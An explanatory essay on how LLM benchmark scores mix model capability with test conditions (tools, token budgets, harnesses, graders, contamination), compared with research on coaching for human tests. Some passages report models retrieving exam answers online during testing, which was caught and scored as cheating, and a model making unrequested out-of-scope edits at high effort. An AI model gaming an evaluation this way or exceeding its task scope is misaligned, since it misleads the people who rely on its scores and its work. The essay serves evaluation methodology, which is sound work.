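# Distinguishing capability from test-taking strategy in LLM benchmark scores

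## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. One of the best known is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues published it in January 2025. In their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, they found that the best model they ran on the full set, OpenAI's o1, answered 8% of the questions correctly. The AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and reports a score of 74.2% on the same benchmark, with tools, on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

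The 66-point rise between the two figures reflects both a better model and more generous test conditions. Phan and colleagues gave every model one standard prompt, which asked for reasoning and then a final answer, and their description of the setup doesn't mention web search or a way to run code. Anthropic's figure comes from a model at its highest effort setting, with tools. In the system card (the technical report that comes with a release) for the preceding model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that "with tools" meant the model could search the web, fetch pages and run code, and could use up to a million tokens, or word-pieces, on a question. The 8% was also low partly by design, because the organisers tried each question on leading models of the time and rejected those the models could answer, so models of that generation started near zero.

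### How items become a score

A benchmark is made up of items, each a single question or task. In Humanity's Last Exam, 24% of the items are multiple-choice with five or more options, and the rest ask for a short answer that has to match the answer key. Because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2, Phan and colleagues had a second language model, o3-mini, compare each response with the key.

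Other benchmarks require different scoring methods. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses seven benchmarks. On the software tasks, unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) decide the result. In a simulated cyberattack, the model earns credit for each of 32 steps it completes. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a judge model gives partial credit using rubrics that physicians wrote.

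On most benchmarks, a model gets 1 or 0 on each item, and its score is the mean, written as a percentage. Evaluators who run each item several times average over the runs too. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.1 ten times on each of the 66 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and reported the mean of the 660 results.

The choice of grader can affect scores substantially. On DRACO, a benchmark of long research questions, changing the judge model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Anthropic cites this finding, from the benchmark's paper, to warn that its own DRACO scores are not comparable with the published ones.

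### The model and the system around it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine those predictions. The weights then stay fixed, so the same model answers every question on an exam. But nobody can test the weights alone, because software has to put each question into a prompt, run the model and pick the answer out of the output. The system being tested is therefore the model and this software together.

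Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block some requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, each with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of up to 2 points. If the gap is more than chance, it comes from the system, because the model is the same. The 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam was also measured with safeguards on. In Fable 5.2, those safeguards send many flagged queries to a less capable model, so that model may have answered a few of the biology questions.

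*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison with motor racing. A test bench measures an engine, while a lap time also depends on the rest of the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Both are valid measurements, but a faster lap does not prove that the engine is better. Similarly, "capability" (or "ability") means what a model can do under stated conditions, as distinct from its score on one occasion.

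### Inference-time methods

Inference means running a trained model. An inference-time method is anything that changes the model's answers during inference without changing its weights.

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it gives its answer. For example, if a train leaves at 9:40 and the trip takes 2 hours 35 minutes, a model asked for the arrival time may write "11:40, then 35 minutes more" before answering "12:15". What the model has written becomes part of its input, so it can use the intermediate result to work out the answer. Many current models write such reasoning by default and have an effort setting that controls how much they write.

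A token budget is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write on one task. A model with a budget of 2,000 tokens may have to stop partway through a proof that needs 3,000, and the grader then records a failure. Two budgets are comparable only if the same tokens count toward both. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the tested model reads and writes, including its reasoning. By this measure, they put the typical published budget for Humanity's Last Exam at 64,000 tokens, and they gave the models they tested 5 million. Other evaluators limit only the output, the number of turns, or the time.

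For a model that works in many steps, it matters a lot whether a token budget counts input as well as output. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Artificial Analysis lists 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for that model on the firm's own suite of tests, or roughly a hundred input tokens for every output token. Such ratios arise because the software typically resends the whole transcript to the model at every step, and each resending counts as input.

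When a model attempts the same item several times, the evaluator may average the results, take a majority vote, or count the item as solved if any attempt is right. Counting any success can raise a score steeply. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent tries. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The feedback a model gets between attempts also affects its score. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the model only that each answer had been saved. In the other, they gave oracle feedback, using the answer key to tell the model whether it was right.

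Tool access lets a model use other software. To multiply two twelve-digit numbers, for example, a model with a code tool can write one line of Python, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the product. With a search tool, the model sends a query and receives a list of results. Developers often publish scores both with and without tools.

A model that uses tools usually works in an agent loop. It reads the task, then calls tools and reads their results until it submits an answer or hits a limit. The software that runs this loop is the harness (many papers say "scaffold"). It builds the prompts, runs the tools, controls how much of the history the model sees and ends the loop. For example, if the task is to find the largest file in a folder, the model calls a tool to list the files, the harness runs it and returns the list, and the model answers with the name of the largest file.

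### One coding task through the loop

Suppose a hotel's booking program has a bug that charges guests who stay over 29 February for one night too few. The benchmark supplies the program's files and a short bug report, and the correct fix is one line long.

The harness first assembles a prompt from the bug report, some standing instructions and a description of the tools. Zhu and colleagues separate the parts of a prompt that belong to the benchmark, such as a required answer format, from the parts the harness's designers chose, such as worked examples, a planning routine or advice on recovering from errors. If the designers told the model to reproduce a bug before fixing it, the model will probably make a test booking for February 2028 and see the wrong bill. Without that instruction, it may guess at the cause and start editing.

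The model now writes some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a search for every file that contains the word "nights". How long it can reason depends on the effort setting and on any cap per call, which McFadyen and colleagues set at 16,000 reasoning tokens. The harness then has to parse the call. If the model left out a closing bracket, one harness may repair the call and run it, while another rejects it and the failed attempt uses up a turn.

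The search runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer with a fixed amount of memory and often a time limit. According to Anthropic, earlier versions of Terminal-Bench were very sensitive to timeouts and computing resources. Version 4.0 allows more time and, on a few tasks, more memory and processing power. On a machine with too little of either, the booking program's tests might never finish, and the model would have no results to work from even if its reasoning was sound.

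Search results, file contents and error messages all go into the transcript. After enough steps, the transcript no longer fits into the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. The harness may then drop the oldest part or have the model replace the earlier turns with a summary, which engineers call context compaction. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens. If the summary leaves out which file holds the night count, the model has to search for it again and use more of its budget.

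Eventually the model changes the line, runs whatever tests it can see and submits, unless a tight limit on turns or tokens ends the run first. If the fix is wrong, the model's chance to recover depends on whether the evaluator allows a second submission and what feedback it gives on the first.

Hidden unit tests then check the result, and some graders assess more than correctness. FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, fails any submission that changes a file outside the scope of the task, so a correct fix to the hotel program would score zero if the model also added a helpful but out-of-scope note to the documentation. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 met more of the correctness criteria as its effort setting rose, but its overall score peaked at medium effort and then fell. At higher effort, the model occasionally made more small, unrequested edits, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring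 file. Telling the model to be brief reduced these edits, but Anthropic reported the scores without that instruction.

### Contamination

A score can also rise because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data or in sources it can look up during the test.

Anthropic's result on ArXivMath illustrates the risk of contamination from training data. The benchmark takes its problems from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on problems from June 2026, but its training data also runs up to June 2026. Anthropic did not check for overlap and says it cannot rule out some contamination.

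On Humanity's Last Exam, the tools may also let a model look up answers, since the questions are public and websites discuss them. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, it blocked sources known to discuss the exam, had another model review every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Detected cheating may add little to a score. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered the result from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector flagged three more instances of cheating, though this correction covers only what the detector caught.

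### What a higher score can mean

When a score rises, the model may have got better at the subject. It may instead have shown more of what it could already do, for instance because a larger token budget let it finish proofs it used to break off. Or it may have got better at the test, for instance by learning that the longest option is often right or that a particular grader favours a particular format. The psychologist Samuel Messick divided the effects of coaching on human test-takers in much the same way.

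The two figures for Humanity's Last Exam are not enough to choose between these explanations, because both the model and the test conditions changed. Testing Fable 5.2 under the conditions of the 2025 paper would show roughly how much the newer model adds by itself. Testing o1 with search, code and a million tokens would show roughly how much the new conditions add.

Scores from a single developer's table are easier to compare. Anthropic lists Fable 5.1 at 65.6% and Fable 5.2 at 74.2%, both with tools, with safeguards on and at the highest effort setting, so most of the 8.6-point difference probably comes from the model. But the two models may use different numbers of tokens at that setting, and a model that scores higher on the exam is not necessarily better at chemistry. The 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same table is harder to compare. Anthropic says in the card for Fable 5.1 that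 it generally takes other developers' figures from their publications or from public leaderboards, and those results may have been obtained with different tools and limits.

Some disagreements over benchmark scores arise because readers want to know different things, not because data is missing. If a model multiplies two numbers by writing a line of Python, readers who want to know whether it can get the correct answer will count that as ability, but those interested in whether it can do arithmetic unaided will not.

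## Deciding which capability the score should show

Suppose a model solves 61% of a set of structural engineering problems, and 83% with a code interpreter. The extra 22 points count as ability if the claim is that the model can solve engineering problems, since engineers use computers too, but as test strategy if the claim is that it can do arithmetic unaided. The evaluator has to choose the claim first, because more testing can't determine which one to make.

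Official guidance follows the same order. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers an evaluation's objectives before test protocols and elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST invited comments on similar draft guidance. That draft also begins with objectives, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

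### Constructs and construct validity

A construct is the ability that a test's makers want to measure, such as mathematical reasoning. Testers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from answers. Construct validity is how well the scores support that inference.

Messick argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. A test may leave out part of the construct or measure something outside it. For example, difficult reading passages in a test of subject knowledge lower the scores of people who know the subject but read poorly. Messick adds that these passages are no flaw if the score is supposed to predict success in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge. Likewise, whether a code interpreter distorts a model's score depends on what the score is supposed to show.

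Many benchmark papers leave unclear what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had an explicit, widely accepted definition. (A later passage in the paper applies the 47.8% to all benchmarks, which is probably loose wording.) Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

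These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues use as an example, is a set of grade-school word problems meant to test reasoning. Its makers saw that arithmetic slips could distort the scores, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would change the benchmark itself to let every model submit an expression, such as 14 × 37 − 5, for the grader to calculate. A model that reasons well but multiplies badly would then no longer lose points. AIME, a mathematics competition, forbids calculators, but its problem-setters choose numbers that are easy to handle, so a high score there is weak evidence that a model can multiply long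 numbers.

In medicine, claims about a model's ability can go well beyond what the benchmark tests. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks built from medical exams. Decades of observing human doctors have shaped those exams, and the researchers see no compelling reason to assume that the exams work the same way for a language model. A good exam score supports the claim that a model can answer exam questions. To claim that it can diagnose patients, an evaluator would need evidence that models with higher exam scores also do better on real cases, and Alaa and colleagues propose using hospital records to check this.

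Sometimes the answer key supports only one of the claims a score might be used to make. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) had 117 people answer items from nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, people agreed with the official labels 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A model that matched every label on that test would get a perfect score but predict poorly how people judge such remarks.

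### Four targets

After defining the ability, the evaluator has to decide which system to test and how much help to allow. Most claims concern one of four targets.

A score can show how a model performs under fixed minimal conditions, where every model gets the same short prompt and token limit, and no tools. This suits narrow questions, such as whether a new training method improved a model's arithmetic, because little besides the model can explain a difference in scores. But the same conditions can handicap one model more than another. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that a fair comparison may require a different prompt for each model, since a wording that suits one may cause another to fail.

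One option is to test the model with standard aids, letting it search the web and run code much as a professional would. The score then better reflects ordinary work, and small arithmetic slips no longer hide good reasoning. But the standard aids change over time, so a rising trend may partly reflect better aids. The aids can also vary from run to run. Zhu and colleagues give the example of BrowseComp, a test of web research whose results depend on the search service and on what is online that day. A later version, BrowseComp-Plus, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents.

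Safety testers usually want the score to show the most that elicitation can achieve, because for them an underestimate is the more dangerous error. If a clumsy prompt makes a model look unable to break into a network, the developer may release the model, and someone more patient may then find a prompt that works. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, success in even one situation may be a concern. Bean and colleagues cite experiments with repeated trials in which the highest scores came from outputs that the model rarely produced, so the model could solve the tasks but was unlikely to do so on a given try. However, the result is only a lower bound, since nobody can show that no better prompt exists, and it may be far above what an ordinary user will see.

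A hospital choosing an assistant needs to know how the deployed system performs, including its built-in instructions, tools and safety filters. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The system then lacks the harmful ability, but the model inside retains it, so testing the system wouldn't show what a thief could do with the model's weights. A system score also doesn't show which component produced the result, and it may go out of date whenever the vendor changes one. Zhu and colleagues add that when a provider's filter rejects a request before it reaches the model, a simple grader may record that the model failed the task.

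### The objection that nobody uses a bare model

One might object that the first of these targets is artificial because people use models inside products, so evaluators should test the products rather than try to separate the model from its harness. Harding and Sharadin partly support this objection. They count even the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the rule for choosing each next token as additions to the model. But they regard the boundary of "the model" as largely a convention, and suggest including whatever stays fixed in all its evaluations.

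Zhu and colleagues accept that a production agent is the right thing to test when choosing which product to deploy, but they argue that comparing models requires a shared harness. A company choosing a model for its own software needs to compare models, as does a researcher who wants to know whether this year's gains came from training or from better agent software. A production agent may be a poor harness for such comparisons, because its designers often tuned it to one model, and other models may lose points for fitting it badly.

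This reply justifies separating the two for comparisons, but the result still depends on the harness. Zhu and colleagues concede that a reference harness isn't neutral either, and harnesses can change rankings as well as scores. A controlled test supports at most a statement such as "model A did better than model B in this harness".

### What it means to have a capability

A model can score low because it lacks an ability or because something keeps it from showing that ability. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) uses a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. Babies seem to know something about gravity, since they stare longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats without support. They drop their toys because their hands are clumsy, which makes them look as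 if they know nothing about gravity.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether such obstacles affect weaker models more. They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, a more demanding and a less demanding form of each task. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or, in the less demanding form, compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. For digit puzzles, they either had the model write the answer or, in the less demanding form, compared the probabilities it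 assigned to a list of options.

Models generally did worse on the demanding forms, and the gap tended to be larger for small models. This trend was statistically significant in three of the four areas. The exception was a set of trick questions, such as what a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between a small model and a large one. It is unclear how much this matters for today's best models, because all 13 models tested were much weaker and had not been trained to follow instructions.

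Hu and Frank distinguish a purer test from an easier one. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while putting the sums in a story adds a demand that has little to do with arithmetic. Whether that demand is extra again depends on the claim. If the claim is about an engineer's work, understanding the story is part of the capability being tested.

Harding and Sharadin's conditional account of capability allows for hidden ability. On this account, a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". Trying means only that the output is best explained as directed at the task. One way to check this is to alter the question. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should change its answer when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model told to output 57 whatever the question also gets 23 + 34 right, but it will still answer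 57 when asked for 24 + 34. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the check and counts successes among the rest.

This account makes sense of several common findings. A model that refuses to write a phishing email hasn't tried, so the refusal is no evidence that it can't. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers will fail when the question changes. The account has more trouble with a model whose safety training works so well that no prompt can get it to try. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin admit that one would want to say the training had removed the ability.

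### How much help is too much

The conditional account needs only one favourable set of conditions to credit a model with a capability, so an evaluator could cheat by putting the answer in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin reply that a model which repeats its prompt isn't trying to do the task, so those outputs don't count. Whether this reply works depends on how the evaluator alters the question.

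Suppose a helper program adds up the numbers in each question and writes the result into the prompt as a hint. For 23 + 34 the hint is 57, and when 24 replaces 23 the hint becomes 58. A model that only copies the hint will change its answer when it should and keep it when it should, so it passes the check. To expose the copying, the evaluator has to change the question and leave the hint alone. Given 24 + 34 and a hint of 57, a copying model answers 57. A model that can add may also defer to the hint, so a wrong answer is a reason to distrust the prompt as a test of addition but doesn't prove that the model can't add. Harding and Sharadin's general advice, to look for changes that would lead to different answers under the rival explanations, covers this case, but the evaluator still has to think of the right change.

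Real elicitation rarely gives away the whole answer, but it can give away part of it. A useful test is whether the help depends on the solution to the particular item. "Check your units" passes because it is the same for every problem. A hint from someone who has already solved the problem, such as which beam will fail first, supplies part of the solution. Feedback from the answer key does too. On a question with four options, a model that rules out each guess marked wrong will reach the correct option by the fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject.

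The rule doesn't cover help that teaches the model how to solve the problems. If a model fails every beam problem until its prompt includes a fifty-page guide to beams, it may have learned the method from the guide. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar problem with fine-tuning, which is further training on a task. They treat the fine-tuned model as a new model, but if it needed very little training to succeed, they take this as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. By the same reasoning, success after a one-line reminder is better evidence of existing ability than success after a fifty-page guide. The evaluator can also give the guide to a much weaker model. If that model then does nearly as well, the first model's success probably comes mostly from the guide.

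A code interpreter satisfies the rule because it has no access to the solutions. But it still does the arithmetic for the model, so the evaluator has to check separately whether the help performs the step that the claim is about.

### Writing the claim down

A claim that settles these questions in advance can take this form:

> Under [conditions], [model or system] achieves [result] on [tasks]. This is evidence that it can [ability], for the purpose of [use].

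Zhu and colleagues would also have evaluators report the versions of the benchmark, harness and grader, the rules for retries, and the uncertainty of the result. For the engineering example, the claim might read:

Model M solved 83% of 200 textbook problems in structural engineering at the first attempt (standard error 2.7 points), using one standard prompt, a Python interpreter and at most 50,000 output tokens per problem. This is evidence that M can solve such problems with a computer. A firm could use that evidence to decide whether its engineers should let M draft load calculations that they then check.

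Under this claim, the 22 points from the interpreter count as ability. A claim about unaided arithmetic would need a test without the interpreter and probably different problems, because textbook writers, like AIME problem setters, may choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy.

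## What test preparation does to human scores

Since the 1950s, researchers have studied how much preparation can raise a test score without raising the ability the test measures. Much of this work concerns the SAT, a US college admissions test, because companies sell courses that promise higher scores. Briggs (2005), in *Meta-Analysis*, counts 36 reports on SAT coaching.

### Three ways coaching can raise a score

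Messick (1981), in *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy*, distinguishes three possible outcomes of coaching. Students may get better at what the test measures, so their scores rise with their ability. They may gain test-taking sophistication (knowing the question types, pacing themselves and guessing when it helps), which raises scores that were too low. Or they may learn test-taking artifice, such as tricks for picking an answer, which makes their scores too high.

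Suppose a student can solve 30 of the 50 questions on a multiple-choice test. She works too slowly to reach six of those 30 and leaves blank whatever she hasn't solved, so she scores 24. A lesson in pacing raises her score to 30, which is more accurate. A month of algebra then teaches her to solve four more questions, and her new score of 34 is also accurate. If she also learns that the longest option is often right on this test, and gains five points on questions she can't solve, her score of 39 overstates her ability by five points.

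Messick counts guessing as test-taking sophistication, although a lucky guess shows no knowledge. This is presumably because other students guess, so a student who leaves blanks looks weaker than an equally able one who guesses.

The line between sophistication and artifice is not always clear. Messick considers artifice only incidental on professionally made tests. Koretz (2008), in *Measuring Up*, is more worried, citing a test-preparation manual that tells students to rule out wrong options because this is often easier than finding the right one. Real problems rarely come with a list of options, so a student who answers equation questions by elimination knows less about equations than the score suggests.

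Koretz also describes a kind of score inflation that involves no tricks. In his example, an employer tests applicants on 40 words to estimate the size of their vocabularies, and someone teaches them those 40 words on the way in. The applicants have learned the words, but their scores no longer indicate how many others they know. This doesn't quite fit any of Messick's outcomes, but it has the same effect as artifice because the test is meant to measure vocabulary in general. The closest equivalent for a language model is contamination.

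### Why raw gains mislead

Students who take no coaching course also improve between two admissions tests, because they are a year older and have seen the test before. If a coaching firm reported that its students gained 85 points, that figure would include improvement the course didn't cause. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* uses a national survey of US students from around 1990. About 3,500 of them took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, and then the SAT itself. Their combined maths and verbal scores rose by 60 points on average. Those who took a commercial course gained roughly 85 points and the rest roughly 55, a difference of 30.

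Even the 30-point difference may overstate the course's effect because of self-selection. In the survey, students who chose to enrol were wealthier and more motivated, and more of them also had private tutors, so they might have gained more even without the course. The estimated effect of a course was 33 points when the analysis controlled only for earlier scores, 22 when it also controlled for family background and school record, and 21 when it added motivation and other preparation. By the last two estimates, the course accounts for only about a quarter of the 85 points.

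Such controls remove only the differences that somebody has measured. In the 1970s, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission studied 556 coached and 1,566 uncoached students. As Briggs recounts, the first estimate of the verbal gain at one firm was 55 points, and controlling for academic and family background reduced it to 30. Don Rock, a researcher at ETS, the testing organisation behind the SAT, then found that students who later enrolled in the course had already been improving faster in verbal than the others. Allowing for this left an effect of 17 points.

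### Coaching for the SAT

Random assignment deals with self-selection more directly, because chance decides who gets the course. In 1973, Evans and Pike ran seven weeks of Saturday-morning maths classes. They randomly assigned students to one of three groups, each of which practised a different type of question, or to a comparison group that learned only general test-taking skills. Their best estimate of the effect was about 25 points, on a scale from 200 to 800. Briggs lists effects of 12, 25 and 11 points for the three groups, which would make 25 the largest effect rather than a typical one. Because the comparison group learned general test-taking skills, these effects are in addition to any gain from those skills.

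Alderman and Powers (1980) studied verbal courses that eight secondary schools already offered. Some courses had more applicants than places, and in other cases the researchers could delay the course for randomly chosen students. They found gains of about 4 to 16 points. Briggs points out that in this and some other experiments, the control students sometimes took a retired version of the SAT that didn't count, and their average scores often fell between tests, perhaps because they didn't try as hard. A drop like that makes the coaching look more effective than it was.

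In an observational study, Powers and Rock (1999) surveyed SAT takers and compared 427 who had taken a commercial course with about 1,650 who hadn't, using several methods to control for self-selection. They estimated that the courses raised scores by 6 to 12 points in verbal and 13 to 26 in maths, though *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* gives their maths range as 13 to 18. These effects were perhaps a quarter of what the firms claimed. The maths estimates also differed by course, with 5 to 17 points at one large firm and 31 to 38 at another.

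SAT section scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 100 points, so most of these effects are between 0.05 and 0.25 standard deviations.

Many of the researchers behind these low estimates worked for the organisations that make the tests, which is a reason to distrust the results. However, *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*, whose author declares no tie to test makers or coaching firms, still puts the effect at 14 to 15 points in maths and 6 to 8 in verbal. A more serious limitation is the length of the courses. Those in the randomised studies that Briggs examined averaged about 16 hours, compared with 36 in the other studies, so the experiments provide little evidence about long courses.

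A small minority of students may gain much more from coaching than the average student. *Are Large Admissions Test Coaching Effects Widespread?* (2023), a study funded by the College Board, which owns the SAT, followed 120,384 students through four years of secondary school. It compared their progress on early tests, which few families pay to prepare for, with their progress up to the SAT. Only 3.4% of students from high-status families and 1.1% from low-status families improved more than expected. The study did not record who had taken a course, so this is indirect evidence about coaching.

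### When a few hours of practice are enough

Preparation raises scores much more on some question types. In the late 1970s, the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, added a section on analytical ability with unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. Swinton and Powers first taught a short course to volunteers at one university, who then scored about 66 points higher, on a scale from 200 to 800, than other students there, after adjusting for verbal and quantitative scores. Powers and Swinton later mailed the course materials to a random sample of test-takers, and about four hours of study at home raised their scores by about 53 points. The GRE's governing board removed the two question types that were easiest to prepare for.

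A follow-up study suggests that much of this quick gain was sophistication rather than artifice. Powers randomly assigned test-takers to ten kinds of preparation, most of them meant to make the new puzzles familiar, then checked how closely each group's analytical scores matched university grades. The match was closer in the groups that spent more time preparing, with a correlation of 0.70 across the ten groups. Unfamiliar instructions had probably kept some students from showing their ability. Ten groups are not many, but the result shows that we can't tell from the size and speed of a gain which of Messick's outcomes produced it.

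Test makers also developed an easy check for this problem. They put a new question type both early and late in the same test and compared the results. If people did noticeably better on the later questions, a little practice was already helping, and coaching would probably help at least as much. A large enough difference justified dropping the question type.

### What the experiments show together

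*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 experiments and quasi-experiments on school exams, admissions tests and English-language tests. On average, preparation raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who prepared would outscore a randomly chosen student who didn't about 57% of the time.

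The average hides large differences between programmes. From the spread that Hao and colleagues report, the true effect of a new programme could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.0. (They print this range as 0.62 to 2.69, apparently because someone converted the limits to exponentials.)

Most of the benefit seems to have been specific to the test. Programmes that taught test-taking skills had an average effect of 0.35, compared with 0.05 for those that didn't. Drilling on the test's own content and format had an effect of 0.32, while broad teaching of the subject area had none (−0.04). Four of the studies checked whether preparation for one test helped on another, such as whether a course for the IELTS English exam raised scores on an Oxford placement test. The average effect was 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

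This pattern fits both sophistication and artifice, because Hao and colleagues count managing time as a test-taking skill, along with eliminating wrong answers. It is also weaker evidence than a single experiment that varied the teaching, because programmes that taught test-taking skills may have differed from the others in other ways. Broad teaching may also need longer to show results. Hao and colleagues advise caution because there were only four studies of transfer.

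### Retaking a test

People also score higher the second time they take a test, even without a course. *Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) combined 50 studies of cognitive ability tests, with 134,436 participants, and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations. The gain was larger when people were coached between tests or took an identical form of the test. A larger meta-analysis, *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), found no further gains after the third sitting.

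Gains in a single study can be much bigger. *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* reports that 203 people gained about 10 IQ points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation, at each of two retests. Their intelligence probably didn't rise by 20 points in that time.

Self-selection is again a problem for admissions tests, because students choose whether to retake them. But students like round numbers, so someone who scores 1190 is more likely to retake the SAT than someone who scores 1200, though the two are almost equally able. To get around the self-selection, Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2018), in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, compared students just below and just above such thresholds. They estimated that one retake raises the score relevant for admission by 0.3 standard deviations.

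When only the best result counts, part of the gain from retaking a test can be luck. If a student's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 30 points, the better of two attempts will on average be about 17 points above her mean score, even if she learned nothing in between.

Practice seems to have made GRE scores more accurate, but it doesn't always have that effect. *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad, 2007) studied 941 candidates who took a test with real consequences. On the retest, scores depended less on general mental ability and more on memory, and they no longer predicted the outcome they were meant to predict. The results may differ because the GRE materials explained an unfamiliar task, whereas these candidates could remember parts of the test. Both studies determined whether practice had made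 scores more accurate by comparing them with something outside the test.

### Audit tests

When schools or teachers are judged by one test, scores on it may rise more than students' proficiency does, which Koretz calls score inflation. Some preparation, such as better teaching or more hours of it, should produce real gains. Shifting lessons towards what the test covers can produce real gains, inflation or both, depending on what teachers neglect as a result. Researchers measure inflation with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared for.

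*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports a study of a large, poor urban school district in the US that used one commercial test until 1986 and then switched to another. The median school's maths result fell by about half a school year at the switch and recovered over the next few years. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

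In 1990, the median school scored about four months of schooling lower on the old test than it had in 1986, and about six months lower than it did on the new test, once both tests used comparable national norms. Students had apparently learned to do well on whichever test the district was using. The pattern was less consistent in reading, where scores on the old test had also fallen by about four months since 1986, but the median school did about equally well on the two tests in 1990.

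The students might have made less effort on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a parallel form of the new test, with different questions and nothing at stake. This group's scores were within a month of the official ones, so lack of effort probably wasn't the explanation, although extra practice could have offset the effect of lower effort.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, which disputes the claim that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the study does not name the district or the tests. Without those names, the results are hard to check. The researchers had promised confidentiality, and another district withdrew shortly before testing because it feared political damage if it were identified.

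Later comparisons used named states and public data. Education Week (2008) reported that Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test from 1992 to 1994 but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared Texas's scores on its state test and the national assessment from 1994 to 1998. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, and by 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one.

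If the national test is a fair check on the state test, between a quarter and a half of the Texas reading gain was real. But two tests of "reading" may cover different skills, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a gap between their results doesn't prove the national test is right. They are less concerned about students making little effort on the national test, because equally low effort every year shouldn't change the trend.

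### Human exams and language models

Exam conditions raise the same questions as preparation. Suppose a student can solve all 40 problems on a maths exam but needs 90 seconds for each. She finishes 30 in 45 minutes and all 40 in an hour. The extra time reveals ability if the claim is about solving the problems, but not if it is about solving them quickly. Whether a calculator reveals ability also depends on the claim, as it did with the code interpreter in the engineering example.

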